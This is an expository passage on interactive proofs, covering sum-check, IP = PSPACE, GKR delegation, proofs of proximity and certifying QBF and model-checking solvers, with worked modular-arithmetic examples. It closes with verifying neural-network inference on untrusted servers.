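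*Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger, 2024) shows that, in general, Arthur always accepts a true claim from an honest Merlin and accepts a false one with probability at most n·d/|F|. They take d to be the total degree, which is 4 here, so the bound is 12/101. They mention that d can also be the largest degree in any single variable, which lowers the bound to 6/101.

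Without the degree check, Merlin could cheat by adding 1 − X¹⁰⁰ to the true first polynomial. Modulo 101, this term equals 1 at X = 0 and 0 everywhere else, so the values at 0 and 1 would add up to the 5 he needs, and the value at r₁ would be correct for 100 of Arthur's 101 possible draws. Arthur must also draw r₁ only after Merlin has sent the polynomial. If Merlin knew in advance that r₁ = 5, he could send 25 + 57X − X², which also passes the first test with a sum of 5 and has the correct value, 83, at X = 5.

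Small omissions like this have caused problems in practice. Garvía Bosshard and colleagues list several proof systems whose published analyses contained errors. One analysis understated the probability of cheating. Another system's public setup data included extra information that made the system insecure, and this flaw affected the cryptocurrency Zcash. They therefore used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every logical step of a proof, to verify the bound for the sum-check protocol. As far as they know, this was the first machine-checked security proof for a protocol of this type whose number of rounds grows with the input.

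For a real formula, p must exceed 2ⁿ, or two different counts could leave the same remainder. Arthur can still work with numbers of this size, because they have only about n binary digits. For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses joined by "and", where each clause is an "or" of three variables or negated variables, the variables occur 1,200 times. Merlin therefore sends at most 1,300 coefficients of 101 bits each, or about 16 kilobytes, and Arthur accepts a false count with probability below 10⁻²⁶. Nobody knows how to replace these 100 rounds with two short messages, and a method that did so for all formulas would collapse the polynomial hierarchy.

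### From counting to PSPACE

In the board game Hex, the player to move can win a given position if there is a move such that for every reply there is another move, and so on, until the board is full and that player has won. A written strategy may need a separate answer for exponentially many lines of play. A computer with little memory can still decide whether the player can win by trying one line at a time and reusing the space. Claims of this form can be written as quantified Boolean formulas, which apply "there is" and "for every" to the variables of a Boolean formula. Every problem in PSPACE can be translated into one.

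Arithmetisation extends to quantifiers. "For every x" becomes the product f(0)·f(1), and "there is an x" becomes f(0) + f(1) − f(0)·f(1), the rule for "or". A true formula then has the value 1 and a false one the value 0. The sum-check protocol can't simply use these rules in place of the sum, because the degree can grow too large. Multiplying f(0) by f(1) can double the degree in every remaining variable, so a formula with 100 quantifiers may lead to polynomials of degree 2¹⁰⁰, too large for Merlin to write down or Arthur to read.

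Shamir avoided this by rewriting the formula before arithmetising it. Alexander Shen found a simpler method, which lowers the degree again after every quantifier. Only the values at 0 and 1 matter for the truth of the formula, so one may replace any polynomial s(x) by

(1 − x)·s(0) + x·s(1),

which has the same values at 0 and 1 and degree at most 1. For x² the result is x. When several variables remain, the replacement treats them one at a time.

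The true statement "for every x there is a y different from x" is enough to see how Arthur checks such a replacement. "x differs from y" has the polynomial x + y − 2xy, of degree 1 in each variable. "There is a y" turns it into 1 − x + x², of degree 2, and the replacement turns that into the constant 1. Arithmetic is again modulo 101:

1. Merlin sends the constant polynomial 1. Arthur checks "for every x" by computing 1 · 1 = 1, and draws x = 5. The claim is now that the reduced polynomial equals 1 at x = 5.
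2. Merlin sends the polynomial before the reduction, s(X) = 1 − X + X². Arthur checks that (1 − 5)·s(0) + 5·s(1) = 1, and draws a new value for x, 7. The claim is now that "there is a y" has the value s(7) = 43 at x = 7.
3. Merlin sends 7 − 13Y, which is x + y − 2xy at x = 7. Its values at 0 and 1 are 7 and −6, and the "or" rule gives 7 − 6 + 42 = 43. Arthur draws y = 3 and gets −32.
4. Arthur computes 7 + 3 − 2 · 7 · 3 = −32 himself and accepts.

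The verifier must draw a new x in the second step because the reduced polynomial at x = 5 depends on the values of s at 0 and 1, not on its value at 5. The extra steps lengthen the conversation to only about n²/2 rounds for a formula with n quantified variables. If the variables occur m times in all, adding up the degrees over all rounds gives an error of at most (n² + m)/p. For n = 100 and m = 1,000, there are 5,150 rounds, and a prime near 2⁶⁴ brings the error below 10⁻¹⁵. The prime no longer has to exceed 2ⁿ, since the values at 0/1 inputs are always 0 or 1.

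Every claim in PSPACE therefore has an interactive proof. The converse also holds: every claim with an interactive proof is in PSPACE. Goldwasser and Sipser's theorem lets us assume that Arthur's coins are public. A computer can then find the highest probability with which any Merlin makes Arthur accept by going through every possible conversation, taking the average where Arthur tosses coins and the maximum where Merlin chooses. There are exponentially many conversations, but the computer only has to keep one branch in memory at a time. Hence IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of all claims with interactive proofs.

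One consequence is that if Merlin can prove the true claims of some type, he can also disprove the false ones, because a machine that decides a question in polynomial memory can report the opposite answer. NP is not known to have this property. Nobody has yet proved that IP is larger than P, the class of problems Arthur can solve alone without coins, since that would require ruling out P = PSPACE.

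### What it costs Merlin

In the first round of the sum-check protocol, Merlin has to add up g over the 0/1 values of all variables but one. The obvious method takes about 2ⁿ evaluations of g for n variables. With 100 variables and a billion evaluations per second, Merlin would need about 40 trillion years, while Arthur's work would take a moment. Wang identifies the honest prover's superpolynomial running time as the main limitation of using sum-check for general computations.

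The simulation of all conversations shows that Merlin can play perfectly with polynomial memory, but it gives no comparable limit on his time. For quantified formulas, the known honest strategies take exponential time. IP = PSPACE therefore describes what Arthur could learn from a prover with unlimited time. Using these protocols on real computations requires claims that an honest prover can prove in polynomial time.

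### Counting with a single message

Williams asked how much work Arthur can avoid if Merlin may send only one message. His Merlin-Arthur proof for counting can be seen as a sum-check that stops after the first message, after which Arthur does the rest himself. In the example above, Merlin would send 2 + X − X². Arthur would draw r = 5, add up g(5, y, z) over the four choices of y and z, and check that the total equals the polynomial's value at 5, which is 83. He would then add the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 to get the count.

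With one variable in the first block and n − 1 in the second, this saves Arthur only about half his work. Williams puts half the variables in each block. He numbers the K = 2^(n/2) settings of the first block and, for each variable j in it, finds a polynomial Ψⱼ(t) whose value at t = k is the value of variable j in setting k. Substituting these polynomials for the first block's variables and summing over the second block gives a polynomial R(t) in one variable, of degree at most K times the degree of g. An honest Merlin sends R. Arthur tests the polynomial he receives at one random point, which takes about 2^(n/2) steps because he has to sum over the second block. If the polynomial passes, he uses a fast method to evaluate it at the numbers of all K settings and adds up the results. The message length and the checking time are both about 2^(n/2), apart from polynomial factors.

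Merlin and Arthur can also divide the work unevenly. If Merlin's message has length 2^ℓ, for any ℓ up to n/2, Arthur needs about 2^(n−ℓ) steps. They can save much more by talking longer, as Williams shows by splitting the variables into more blocks and running one round for each block but the last:

| Messages from Merlin | Proof length and checking time | For n = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| none (Arthur counts alone) | 2ⁿ steps, no proof | about 10¹⁸ |
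| 1 | 2^(n/2) | about 10⁹ |
| 3 | 2^(n/4) | 32,768 |
| 5 | 2^(n/6) | 1,024 |
| n (sum-check) | polynomial | – |

The figures leave out polynomial factors, which are considerable for small n. The one-message proof also works for other sums. For example, suppose Merlin claims to know how many round trips on a map of n towns visit every town exactly once. Arthur can check a proof of that number in about 2^(n/2) steps, whereas Karp's classical counting method takes about 2ⁿ.

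For quantified formulas, Williams gives a three-message protocol that takes about 2^(2n/3) steps. Arthur sends a random prime, Merlin replies with a proof, and Arthur tosses coins to check it. The growing degree is again a problem, which the protocol handles by limiting the number of products instead of lowering the degree after each quantifier. If more than half of the last 2n/3 quantifiers are "for every", Merlin disproves the negated claim, in which "for every" and "there is" change places. This leaves at most n/3 products, so the degree stays near 2^(n/3). Balancing the length of the proof against the size of the remaining formula gives the exponent 2n/3.

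### The conjecture that fell, and what happened in 2026

Williams was aiming at a family of conjectures about k-CNF formulas, which are clauses joined by "and", each an "or" of at most k variables or negated variables. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that deciding whether a 3-CNF formula has a solution takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. Its strong form is the conjecture that no method can reduce the exponent in 2ⁿ by the same constant factor for every k. Marco Carmosino, Russell Impagliazzo and colleagues proposed the further assumption that, even with Merlin's help over a constant number of rounds, Arthur cannot confirm substantially faster than 2ⁿ that a k-CNF formula has no solution. The one-message proof halves the exponent, which refutes the Merlin-Arthur version of this assumption and therefore the Arthur-Merlin version too. It also works for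 a much wider class of formulas and proves the exact number of solutions.

Carmosino and colleagues had also proposed a nondeterministic version of the conjecture, for written proofs that Arthur checks without coins. The 2016 protocol did not refute that version. Arthur's test compares two polynomials of degree about 2^(n/2) at one random point, and each evaluation takes him about 2^(n/2) steps. The obvious way to avoid coins is to compare the polynomials at more points than their degree, which brings the total back to about 2ⁿ steps. Williams concluded that either a small number of coins can shorten proofs considerably or the nondeterministic conjecture is false.

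In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms that count the solutions of a k-CNF formula, for every fixed k, in 2^(O(n·log log n/√log n)) steps. The exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of n, so if the algorithms are correct, ETH and its strong form are both false. The nondeterministic version would also be false, because Arthur could run the algorithm without needing a proof. OpenAI published a version with a slightly weaker bound that the proof-checking program Lean has verified. Lance Fortnow, one of the inventors of the sum-check protocol, wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof himself but thought it safe to assume that ETH was false. He also reported that OpenAI would work with Impagliazzo, Mohan Paturi and Ryan Williams to verify and study the proof. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues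 already treat the refutation as established in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026).

The one-message proof is now less interesting in theory for k-CNF formulas, but it keeps almost all of its advantage at realistic sizes. If the hidden constant in the new exponent is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the bound drops below 2ⁿ only when n exceeds 65,536, and below 2^(n/2) only when n exceeds 2²⁵⁶. The new algorithms also need a fixed limit on clause length. Brunner and colleagues point out that the analogous hypothesis without this limit remains open. For formulas with clauses of any length, the proof with Merlin's help still takes about 2^(n/2) steps, while no known algorithm beats 2ⁿ by a constant factor in the exponent.

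### Where arithmetisation fails

An oracle is a source of answers that a computation can query but not inspect, and each query counts as one step. Most early theorems about complexity classes relativise, meaning they stay true if all the machines involved have access to the same oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, because there is an oracle for which some coNP claims have no interactive proof. Fortnow and Michael Sipser constructed such an oracle two years before Shamir's proof.

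The claim is that the oracle answers "no" for all 2ⁿ strings of length n. A machine with polynomial memory can decide this by querying them all in turn. Suppose Merlin could also prove it to an Arthur who makes at most a million queries, and let n = 100. If the oracle always answers "no", Arthur accepts with probability at least 2/3. His million queries cover so few of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings that there must be one he queries with probability below 10⁻²³. Now suppose the answer for that string is changed to "yes". The claim is now false, but Merlin can behave exactly as he did before, and Arthur will almost never notice a difference, so he still accepts with probability of almost 2/3. Soundness allows at most 1/3. Fortnow and Sipser constructed one oracle that defeats every possible protocol by making a change of this kind at a different string length for each protocol.

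With an oracle, the sum-check protocol fails at its last step. Arthur has to evaluate g at a random point such as (5, 7, 10), which he can do if g comes from a formula he can read. But an oracle answers only for strings of zeros and ones. A low-degree polynomial matches all its answers, but Arthur may need all 2ⁿ of them to evaluate that polynomial at a random point. Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that the theorem holds again if Arthur can query such a polynomial as well as the oracle.

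Richard Chang, Benny Chor, Oded Goldreich and colleagues proved in 1994 that IP and PSPACE differ with probability 1 when independent coin tosses determine an oracle's answers, so the Fortnow–Sipser oracle is not an artificial exception.

### Several provers

Michael Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Wigderson introduced protocols in 1988 in which Arthur questions two or more provers who cannot communicate with each other during the conversation. A single Merlin can fit each answer to everything Arthur has asked so far. Arthur can prevent this by asking a second prover one of the questions. That prover doesn't know what else Arthur has asked, so its answers amount to a fixed table. László Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that such protocols cover exactly NEXP, the claims with written proofs of up to exponential length (MIP = NEXP), which is provably a larger class than NP. A single Merlin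 is enough if he writes down the table before Arthur tosses his coins, and Arthur then only has to look up a few entries. Sanjeev Arora, Lund and several others developed this idea into the PCP theorem of 1992. By this theorem, Merlin can rewrite any NP proof, making it only polynomially longer, so that Arthur needs to read just a constant number of its bits. Arthur always accepts a correct proof, and he rejects any purported proof of a false claim with probability at least 1/2.

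In 2020, Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen proved MIP* = RE, which means that two provers who share entangled quantum particles can convince Arthur that a given program eventually stops. No algorithm can decide in general whether a program stops. Entanglement lets the provers correlate their answers but not send messages. This gives them new ways to cheat, but Arthur can also use it to set them harder tasks. In both settings with several provers, soundness depends on the provers being unable to communicate, which Arthur cannot establish by asking them questions.

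## How can a weak machine check a large computation?

A customer who rents a server cannot use the protocols behind IP = PSPACE, because the known honest provers may need exponential time, even to prove a result the server computed in a few seconds. In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum presented a protocol for claims that a computer can decide in polynomial time. Arthur could decide such claims alone, so the protocol is useful only if it takes him much less time. In the full version, *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), they call the honest prover a "muggle", the Harry Potter word for a person without magic.

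An interactive proof is doubly efficient if the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier runs in time close to linear in the input length. Soundness holds even against provers with unlimited computing power, so it needs no cryptographic assumption. Such proofs exist only for claims that can be decided in polynomial time, possibly with randomness, because the verifier could simulate the whole exchange with the honest prover and see whether it accepts.

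### From the output back to the input

The Goldwasser–Kalai–Rothblum (GKR) protocol works on arithmetic circuits, whose gates each add or multiply two numbers. The circuit has layers, and every gate takes its two numbers from the layer below:

```
output          36            3 · 12
layer 1       3    12         1 + 2 and 3 · 4
inputs       1  2  3  4
```

Arthur could ask Merlin for the value of every gate and check a few at random, but he would probably miss a single wrong gate among a million. The protocol therefore turns each layer into a polynomial, so that one wrong gate changes the values at almost all points. It first numbers the layer's gates in binary. The layer's multilinear extension is the only polynomial with degree at most 1 in each variable that equals the value of gate g when the variables are the binary digits of g. Layer 1 above becomes V₁(x) = 3 + 9x, and the inputs become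 V₂(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y.

Neighbouring layers satisfy the equation

Vᵢ(z) = Σ [ addᵢ(z, u, w)·(Vᵢ₊₁(u) + Vᵢ₊₁(w)) + multᵢ(z, u, w)·Vᵢ₊₁(u)·Vᵢ₊₁(w) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs u, w of gate numbers in the layer below. The wiring polynomial addᵢ equals 1 if gate z adds the values of gates u and w, and 0 for all other gate numbers. The polynomial multᵢ does the same for multiplication. When z is the number of a gate, only one term survives and the equation describes what that gate does. Both sides have degree at most 1 in each digit of z, so they also agree at every other point z. The right-hand side is a sum over 0/1 inputs, and Merlin can prove its value with the sum-check protocol.

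In the example, Merlin claims that the output is 36. The output gate multiplies gates 0 and 1, so its wiring polynomial is (1 − u)·w. With arithmetic modulo 101:

1. Merlin sends 36 + 72X − 7X², whose values at 0 and 1 are 36 and 0. Their sum is 36, as it should be. Arthur draws 5 and gets the value 19.
2. Merlin sends 30Y + 90Y², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 19. Arthur draws 7 and gets 75.
3. Arthur now has to check that (1 − 5)·7·V₁(5)·V₁(7) = 75, but he does not know V₁. Merlin claims that V₁(5) = 48 and V₁(7) = 66, and these values pass the check.
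4. Two claims would become four in the next layer and eight in the one after. To prevent this, Merlin sends the values of V₁ along the line through the points 5 and 7, as the polynomial 48 + 18t. Arthur checks that it gives 48 at t = 0 and 66 at t = 1, draws t = 3, and is left with the single claim that V₁(11) = 1.

The second layer works the same way, with a sum-check over four variables because its gate numbers have two digits each. It ends with one claim about the inputs, for example that V₂(8, 20) = 37. Arthur knows the inputs, so he can check this claim himself by computing 1 + 16 + 20.

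If Merlin's output is wrong, the sum-check leaves him with a wrong value for V₁(5) or V₁(7), unless Arthur's random draws happen to help him. His polynomial for the line is then wrong too, and it agrees with the true one at only a few points. So Merlin is almost always left with a false claim about the inputs, which Arthur can check himself. For gate numbers with s digits, the sum-check fails to catch a false claim with probability at most 4s/p per layer, and the line step with probability at most s/p. Over d layers, Arthur therefore accepts a wrong output with probability at most 5sd/p.

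For a circuit with 100 layers of 2²⁰ gates each (about 105 million gates) and p = 2⁶¹ − 1, the error is below 10⁻¹⁴. Merlin sends about 14,000 numbers, or 113 kilobytes, over about 4,100 rounds. Besides evaluating the wiring polynomials, Arthur reads the million inputs once and does a little arithmetic in each round.

### Wiring, memory and Merlin's time

In step 3 Arthur had to evaluate the wiring polynomial at (5, 7). In a large circuit this polynomial has one term per gate, and adding them would take Arthur as long as running the circuit. Regular wiring avoids this problem. For example, if gate g always reads gates 2g and 2g + 1, the polynomial is a product with about one factor per digit of g. The 2008 theorem requires wiring that a machine with very little memory can compute. For irregular wiring, Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler point out in *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming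 Interactive Proofs* (2011) that Arthur can evaluate the polynomial before he has any data, since the wiring does not depend on the input. To do this, he has to flip his coins in advance and keep the results secret until their round comes.

Arthur doesn't have to store the data, because the protocol needs the input polynomial's value at only one point, and that point depends only on his coins. If he draws (8, 20) before the data arrives, he can multiply the four inputs by 133, −140, −152 and 160 as they arrive and keep a running total, which ends at 37. Cormode and colleagues showed that Arthur can run the whole protocol with only a few numbers in memory, which suits a customer who sends data to the cloud because it doesn't fit on a laptop.

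They also made Merlin much faster. A layer with a million gates has about a trillion pairs (u, w), but each gate of the layer above uses only one of them. Merlin can go through the gates instead of the pairs, so his running time grows as the size of the circuit times a logarithmic factor. Thaler removed that factor for circuits with regular wiring in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013), and Tiancheng Xie and colleagues removed it for all layered circuits in 2019.

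The amount of computation Merlin had to do still limited early implementations. *Verifiable Computation with Massively Parallel Interactive Proofs* (2012) describes a version for parallel hardware that made Merlin 40 to 100 times faster. This version saved Arthur time even on a single computation, while a competing system based on cryptography saved him time only on batches of several dozen. Ten years later, Woodcock and colleagues found that Merlin's workload still confined practical systems to smaller computations.

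### Long computations in a few rounds

The number of rounds in the GKR protocol grows with the depth of the circuit, and so does Arthur's time. Matrix multiplication has a shallow circuit because most of the work can be done in parallel. But if each of a billion steps depends on the result of the previous one, the circuit has about a billion layers, and Arthur saves no time compared with running the computation himself.

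*Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2016) gives doubly efficient proofs for such computations, provided that they take polynomial time and use little memory. Suppose Merlin sends the contents of the memory after every million steps. Arthur then has 1,000 claims to check, each about a million steps, and all of them have to be true. Testing one at random would miss a single false claim 999 times out of 1,000, and testing them all separately would save no time. The paper's main contribution is a way to prove many claims of the same kind together with much less work than proving each one separately. Merlin can then split each million-step piece into 1,000 smaller pieces, and then split those again.

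A billion steps need only three levels of splitting. If the number of pieces is a fixed power of the running time, the number of levels is constant, and so is the number of rounds. The joint proof relies on protocols in which Merlin almost certainly loses if he departs from the one prescribed way of answering, even when the claim is true. The computation's memory must be below a small power of the input length, because Merlin sends its contents many times and Arthur has to read them in nearly linear time. Earlier constant-round protocols with similar efficiency were arguments, which are sound only against provers with limited computing power.

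### Checking an input without reading it

In the GKR protocol, Arthur reads the whole input. An interactive proof of proximity lets him read only a small part, in exchange for weaker soundness. He must still accept valid inputs, but he only has to reject inputs that are far from valid, meaning that at least a fraction ε of their characters would have to change to make them valid. Soundness has to be weaker because if Merlin made a valid text of a billion letters invalid by changing one letter, Arthur would almost never read that letter.

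Suppose Merlin claims that a text of a billion letters consists of two even-length palindromes, one after the other. He sends the position where the first one ends, which takes 30 bits. Arthur picks random letters and compares each with its mirror image in the same palindrome. Changing one letter in every mismatched pair would make the claim true. So if at least 1% of the letters must change to make it true, at least ten million of the 500 million pairs are mismatched. Each test then finds a mismatch with probability at least 2%, and after 700 tests, or 1,400 letters, the chance of having found none is below one in a million. Without Merlin's help, Arthur would have to read on the order of √n letters of a text with n letters.

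Merlin's message here depends only on the text, as in MA. In an AM proof of proximity, he sees Arthur's coin flips before writing his message. *An Exponential Separation Between MA and AM Proofs of Proximity* (Gur, Liu and Rothblum, 2021) shows that for one property, an AM proof needs only about log n bits, counting both the message and the part of the input that Arthur reads, while every MA proof needs roughly n^(1/4).

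Guy Rothblum, Salil Vadhan and Avi Wigderson showed in 2013 that proximity proofs also exist for a wide class of computations, those with shallow circuits. Arthur can check these with about √n queries and about √n bits from Merlin.

### A solver that proves its answers

GKR makes Merlin efficient by following a circuit for the computation. This approach doesn't suit programs that decide quantified Boolean formulas, because they rely on clever data structures and the equivalent circuit may be exponentially larger than the work they do. Engineers use these programs to check critical hardware and software, but the programs have bugs. Some of the programs produce written proofs, which can take up petabytes for hard formulas. The interactive protocols for PSPACE would give Arthur far less to read, but their textbook provers go through all 2ⁿ inputs.

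*Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) showed that a common data structure, the binary decision diagram (BDD), already contains what Merlin needs. A BDD represents a Boolean function as a series of tests. Each node tests one variable and leads to one smaller diagram if the variable is 0 and to another if it is 1. Nodes that would represent the same function share one copy. The diagram for "x or y" tests x, returns true if x is 1, and otherwise tests y. BDDs can stay small even when a function has billions of solutions.

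To turn a diagram into a polynomial, replace a node that tests x and leads to u or v by

(1 − x)·u + x·v.

For "x or y" this gives (1 − x)·y + x = x + y − xy, the usual arithmetisation. In general it gives the polynomial with degree at most 1 in each variable. Merlin can evaluate this polynomial at any point by visiting each node once, instead of adding up exponentially many terms. Its value at x = y = … = ½ is the average over all 0/1 inputs. For "x or y" the average is ¾, because three of the four inputs are solutions. Arthur can therefore check the number of solutions by checking this one value. Modulo an odd prime, ½ stands for the number that gives 1 when doubled.

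The protocol then works backwards through the formula. For "A and B", Merlin sends the values of A and B at the current point, and Arthur checks that their product equals the claimed value. Quantifiers work as in the protocol for PSPACE, and Shen's method lowers the degree after each "and" or "or". If several later parts of the formula use the same earlier part, Arthur merges the claims about it into one. At the end he has only claims about single variables, which he can check directly. For a formula with n variables and m parts, he accepts a false answer with probability at most 4nm/p.

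Before the degree-lowering steps, the polynomial for "A and B" can have degree 2 in a variable, so an ordinary BDD cannot represent it. Couillard and colleagues found that the solver's intermediate diagrams can represent it. To build the BDD for "A and B", the solver starts with an unfinished node that stands for the product A·B. It replaces this node with one that tests the first variable x and leads to the products A₀·B₀ and A₁·B₁, where the subscript is the value of x, and then continues with the next variable. The new diagram has the polynomial (1 − x)·A₀B₀ + x·A₁B₁, which is what Merlin needs after lowering the degree in x. The solver therefore produces every polynomial in the protocol while solving the problem, and only has to store the intermediate stages.

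They tested their program, blic, on 172 formulas from a 2022 competition, all of them false, with a limit of ten minutes. It solved 96. CAQE, which gives no certificates, solved 98, and the certifying solvers PGBDDQ and DepQBF solved 91 and 87. Running the prover took about 2.8 times as long as solving alone. The team left out the competition's other main track, whose many variables make BDD solvers slow. On a family of formulas about a domino game, the largest instance that was true gave:

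| | blic | PGBDDQ |
|---|---|---|
| Solving and certifying | 25 seconds | 81 minutes |
| Data for the verifier | 132 MiB | 7,465 MiB |
| Checking | 0.95 seconds | 86 minutes |

PGBDDQ and its checker are Python programs that handle proofs as text. This accounts for part of the gap, but it can hardly explain all of a 5,000-fold difference in checking time. The error bounds were 10⁻⁸·⁹ on the competition formulas and 10⁻⁹·² on the domino game, somewhat weaker than the 10⁻¹⁰ stated in the abstract. Running the protocol a second time squares these bounds. The user has to trust only the verifier, which implements the protocol in about 400 lines of code.

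### Certifying a model checker

Model checking means testing a system exhaustively against a specification. *iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) applies the same approach to a model checker for Computation Tree Logic, a language for statements about what a system can or must do.

Take a process that is idle (00), waiting (01), running (10) or crashed (11). It goes from idle to waiting, from waiting to running, and from running to idle or crashed, and it stays crashed once it has crashed. The specification requires that an idle process can reach the running state. The solver works backwards from that state. If Pre(C) is the set of states from which one step leads into C, the run looks like this:

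```
C0 = {running}
C1 = C0 or Pre(C0)       C1 differs from C0
C2 = C1 or Pre(C1)       C2 differs from C1
C3 = C2 or Pre(C2)       C3 equals C2, so stop
                         no idle state lies outside C3: true
```

This list is the execution trace. The left column contains the operations the solver carried out on BDDs, and the right column contains the assertions that explain its decisions. Merlin sends the trace, and Arthur checks the assertions without carrying out the operations. The trace can be short even if the sets contain billions of states, because each set takes only one line.

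With x and y for the two digits of a state, C1 has the polynomial x + y − 2xy and C2 has 1 − xy. Suppose a faulty solver claimed that C2 equals C1 and stopped too early. It would miss the idle state and report that the specification fails. To check the claim, Arthur picks a random point, say (5, 7), and asks Merlin for the values of both polynomials there, modulo 101. The true values are 43 and 67. The polynomials agree only if x = 1 or y = 1, which is true of about 2% of points, so Merlin almost always has to give a false value for one of them to defend the claim. Arthur then follows that value back through the trace, as in the solver for quantified formulas, until he reaches a false claim about a single variable. When Merlin claims that two sets differ, he names a point where their polynomials differ, and Arthur traces both values.

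A written certificate would have to prove assertions such as "C3 equals C2" without any questions from the verifier. This assertion means that two formulas agree on all 2ⁿ inputs, and a single counterexample would refute it, so it is a coNP claim. If all such claims had written proofs of polynomial length, NP would equal coNP. Czerner and colleagues conclude that certificates are exponentially long in the worst case unless NP = coNP, but NP ≠ coNP would only rule out polynomial length. Some formulas do need exponentially long proofs in resolution, a standard format for solvers' proofs. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes.

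The team tested iSMC on hardware designs from a 2025 competition, with p = 2⁶¹ − 1 and a 15-minute limit for the prover. The error bound never exceeded 2.54·10⁻⁷, or about one in four million. Arthur never needed more than 3.6 seconds and was on average 33 times faster than Merlin. Merlin took twice as long as the solver alone, which was on average 5.84 times slower than NuSMV, an established model checker that does not certify its answers. Multiplying these averages gives a rough estimate that a certified answer takes twelve times as much computing as an uncertified one. Czerner and colleagues attribute the slowdown mainly to a fast BDD operation that NuSMV uses and that nobody yet knows how to certify directly.

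These figures cover only the 53 designs that iSMC solved within the time limit. Arthur's time grows with the length of the trace, so he saves the most time compared with Merlin when each operation handles large diagrams. On some designs with long traces and small diagrams, he needed almost as much time as Merlin. The trace can also be exponentially long. A 64-bit counter that starts at 0 takes 2⁶⁴ − 1 steps to reach its highest value, and the backward search would need as many rounds. Repeatedly squaring the step relation, so that it covers 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on, always gives a short trace but makes the solver much slower.

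A second version of the protocol uses less memory but doesn't guard against a malicious Merlin. In the original, the solver works from the inputs to the result while Arthur asks his questions in the opposite order, so Merlin has to keep every diagram until the end. The second version reverses the questions, so Merlin can delete diagrams as he goes. Suppose Merlin falsely claims that "x and x" has two solutions. He has to send a quadratic polynomial q with q(0) + q(1) = 2, and Arthur tests whether q(r) = r² at a random r. In the original order Merlin chooses q before he knows r and almost always fails, but in the reversed order he has already seen r and can choose q to fit it. If r = 5, for example, he can send (3X² + 5X)/4, which passes both tests.

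The reversed version is therefore sound only if Merlin keeps no record of earlier questions. This assumption is reasonable for public code that may have bugs, but a customer cannot make it about a hostile server. Czerner and colleagues used the reversed version when they compared iSMC with the 2023 software, and iSMC needed about a sixteenth of the memory on average.

### Certificates in linear algebra

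Freivalds' check needs only the product, but other results about matrices are harder to verify. *Essentially Optimal Interactive Certificates in Linear Algebra* (Dumas and Kaltofen, 2014) gives short protocols for several of them. Each takes Arthur little more time than reading the matrix and the result.

In one protocol, Merlin sends Arthur the characteristic polynomial of a matrix A, which is the determinant of XI − A, where I is the identity matrix. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), it is X² − 5X − 2. Suppose Merlin sends X² − 4X − 2 instead. Arthur draws a random number, say 10, and Merlin has to send the determinant of 10I − A with a separate certificate for it. The determinant is 48, but Merlin's polynomial gives 58, so Arthur rejects the polynomial. For an n × n matrix, the characteristic polynomial has leading term Xⁿ. Two different polynomials with that leading term agree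 at no more than n − 1 points, so Arthur can draw from a fairly small range of numbers.

Merlin can convince Arthur that a square matrix A has an inverse. Arthur sends a random column b, and Merlin replies with a column w such that Aw = b. If A has no inverse, most columns b have no such w. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), the second entry of Aw is always twice the first, and modulo 101 a random b has this form with probability 1/101. Dumas and Kaltofen use this test as half of a certificate for the rank of a matrix, the number of its independent rows. To check the certificate, Arthur mainly has to multiply the matrix by a column twice. For a matrix with a million rows and ten nonzero entries in each, that takes about 20 million multiplications, although the full matrix has a trillion entries.

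Interaction can also save space. Some results come with an equation A = SFS⁻¹, where F is a simpler matrix. The entries of S can have about n digits each, so writing them all down can take about n³ digits. An earlier certificate by Erich Kaltofen, Michael Nehring and David Saunders, which Arthur could check without asking questions, stored the matrices modulo many primes and took about as much space. In the interactive version, Merlin first commits to F. Arthur then picks one prime at random, and Merlin sends S modulo that prime only. A wrong F usually fails, because a nonzero number has few prime factors. A 300-digit number, for example, has fewer than 100 prime factors above 1,000.

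Matrix computations have circuits, so the GKR protocol could verify them too. It needs less communication than these certificates, in which Merlin can send enough numbers to fill one or several columns or even a whole matrix. With the certificates, however, Arthur doesn't need to know how Merlin found the result, so Merlin can use whatever software is fastest, and for several of them his extra work becomes negligible for large matrices. Dumas and Kaltofen also let a hash function replace Arthur's random choices, as in the hashed version of Freivalds' check. The hash must cover both the matrix and the result, or Merlin would know the test point before he chose his polynomial.

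## Can someone prove that a neural network produced a given output?

A customer who sends a prompt to a hosted language model gets text back and can't tell which model wrote it. The provider may have used a smaller model, stored its weights with fewer digits than advertised or cut the answer short. The claim to be proved is

y = F(W, x, r),

where x is the prompt, W the network's weights (the numbers fixed by training), r the random seed used to choose among likely next words, and y the answer. F is the complete recipe for computing y, including every rounding step. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, states the claim in this form and requires that the provider has committed to W and did not choose r. Otherwise it could try seeds until it got an answer it liked.

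The protocol for layered circuits could in principle check a neural network's computation. Most of that computation is matrix multiplication, which is unusually efficient to prove, but the steps between the multiplications are harder to prove.

### SafetyNets

In *SafetyNets*, Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017) presented what they believed was the first system for verifying deep neural networks run on an untrusted cloud. Each layer of such a network multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to every result.

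Let the table A from the example of Freivalds' check hold the weights, and let the columns of B be a batch of two inputs. Their multilinear extensions are A(q, j) = 1 + 2q + j and B(j, r) = 5 + 2j + r. The correct product has the extension Z(q, r) = 19 + 24q + 3r + 4qr, and

Z(q, r) = A(q, 0)·B(0, r) + A(q, 1)·B(1, r).

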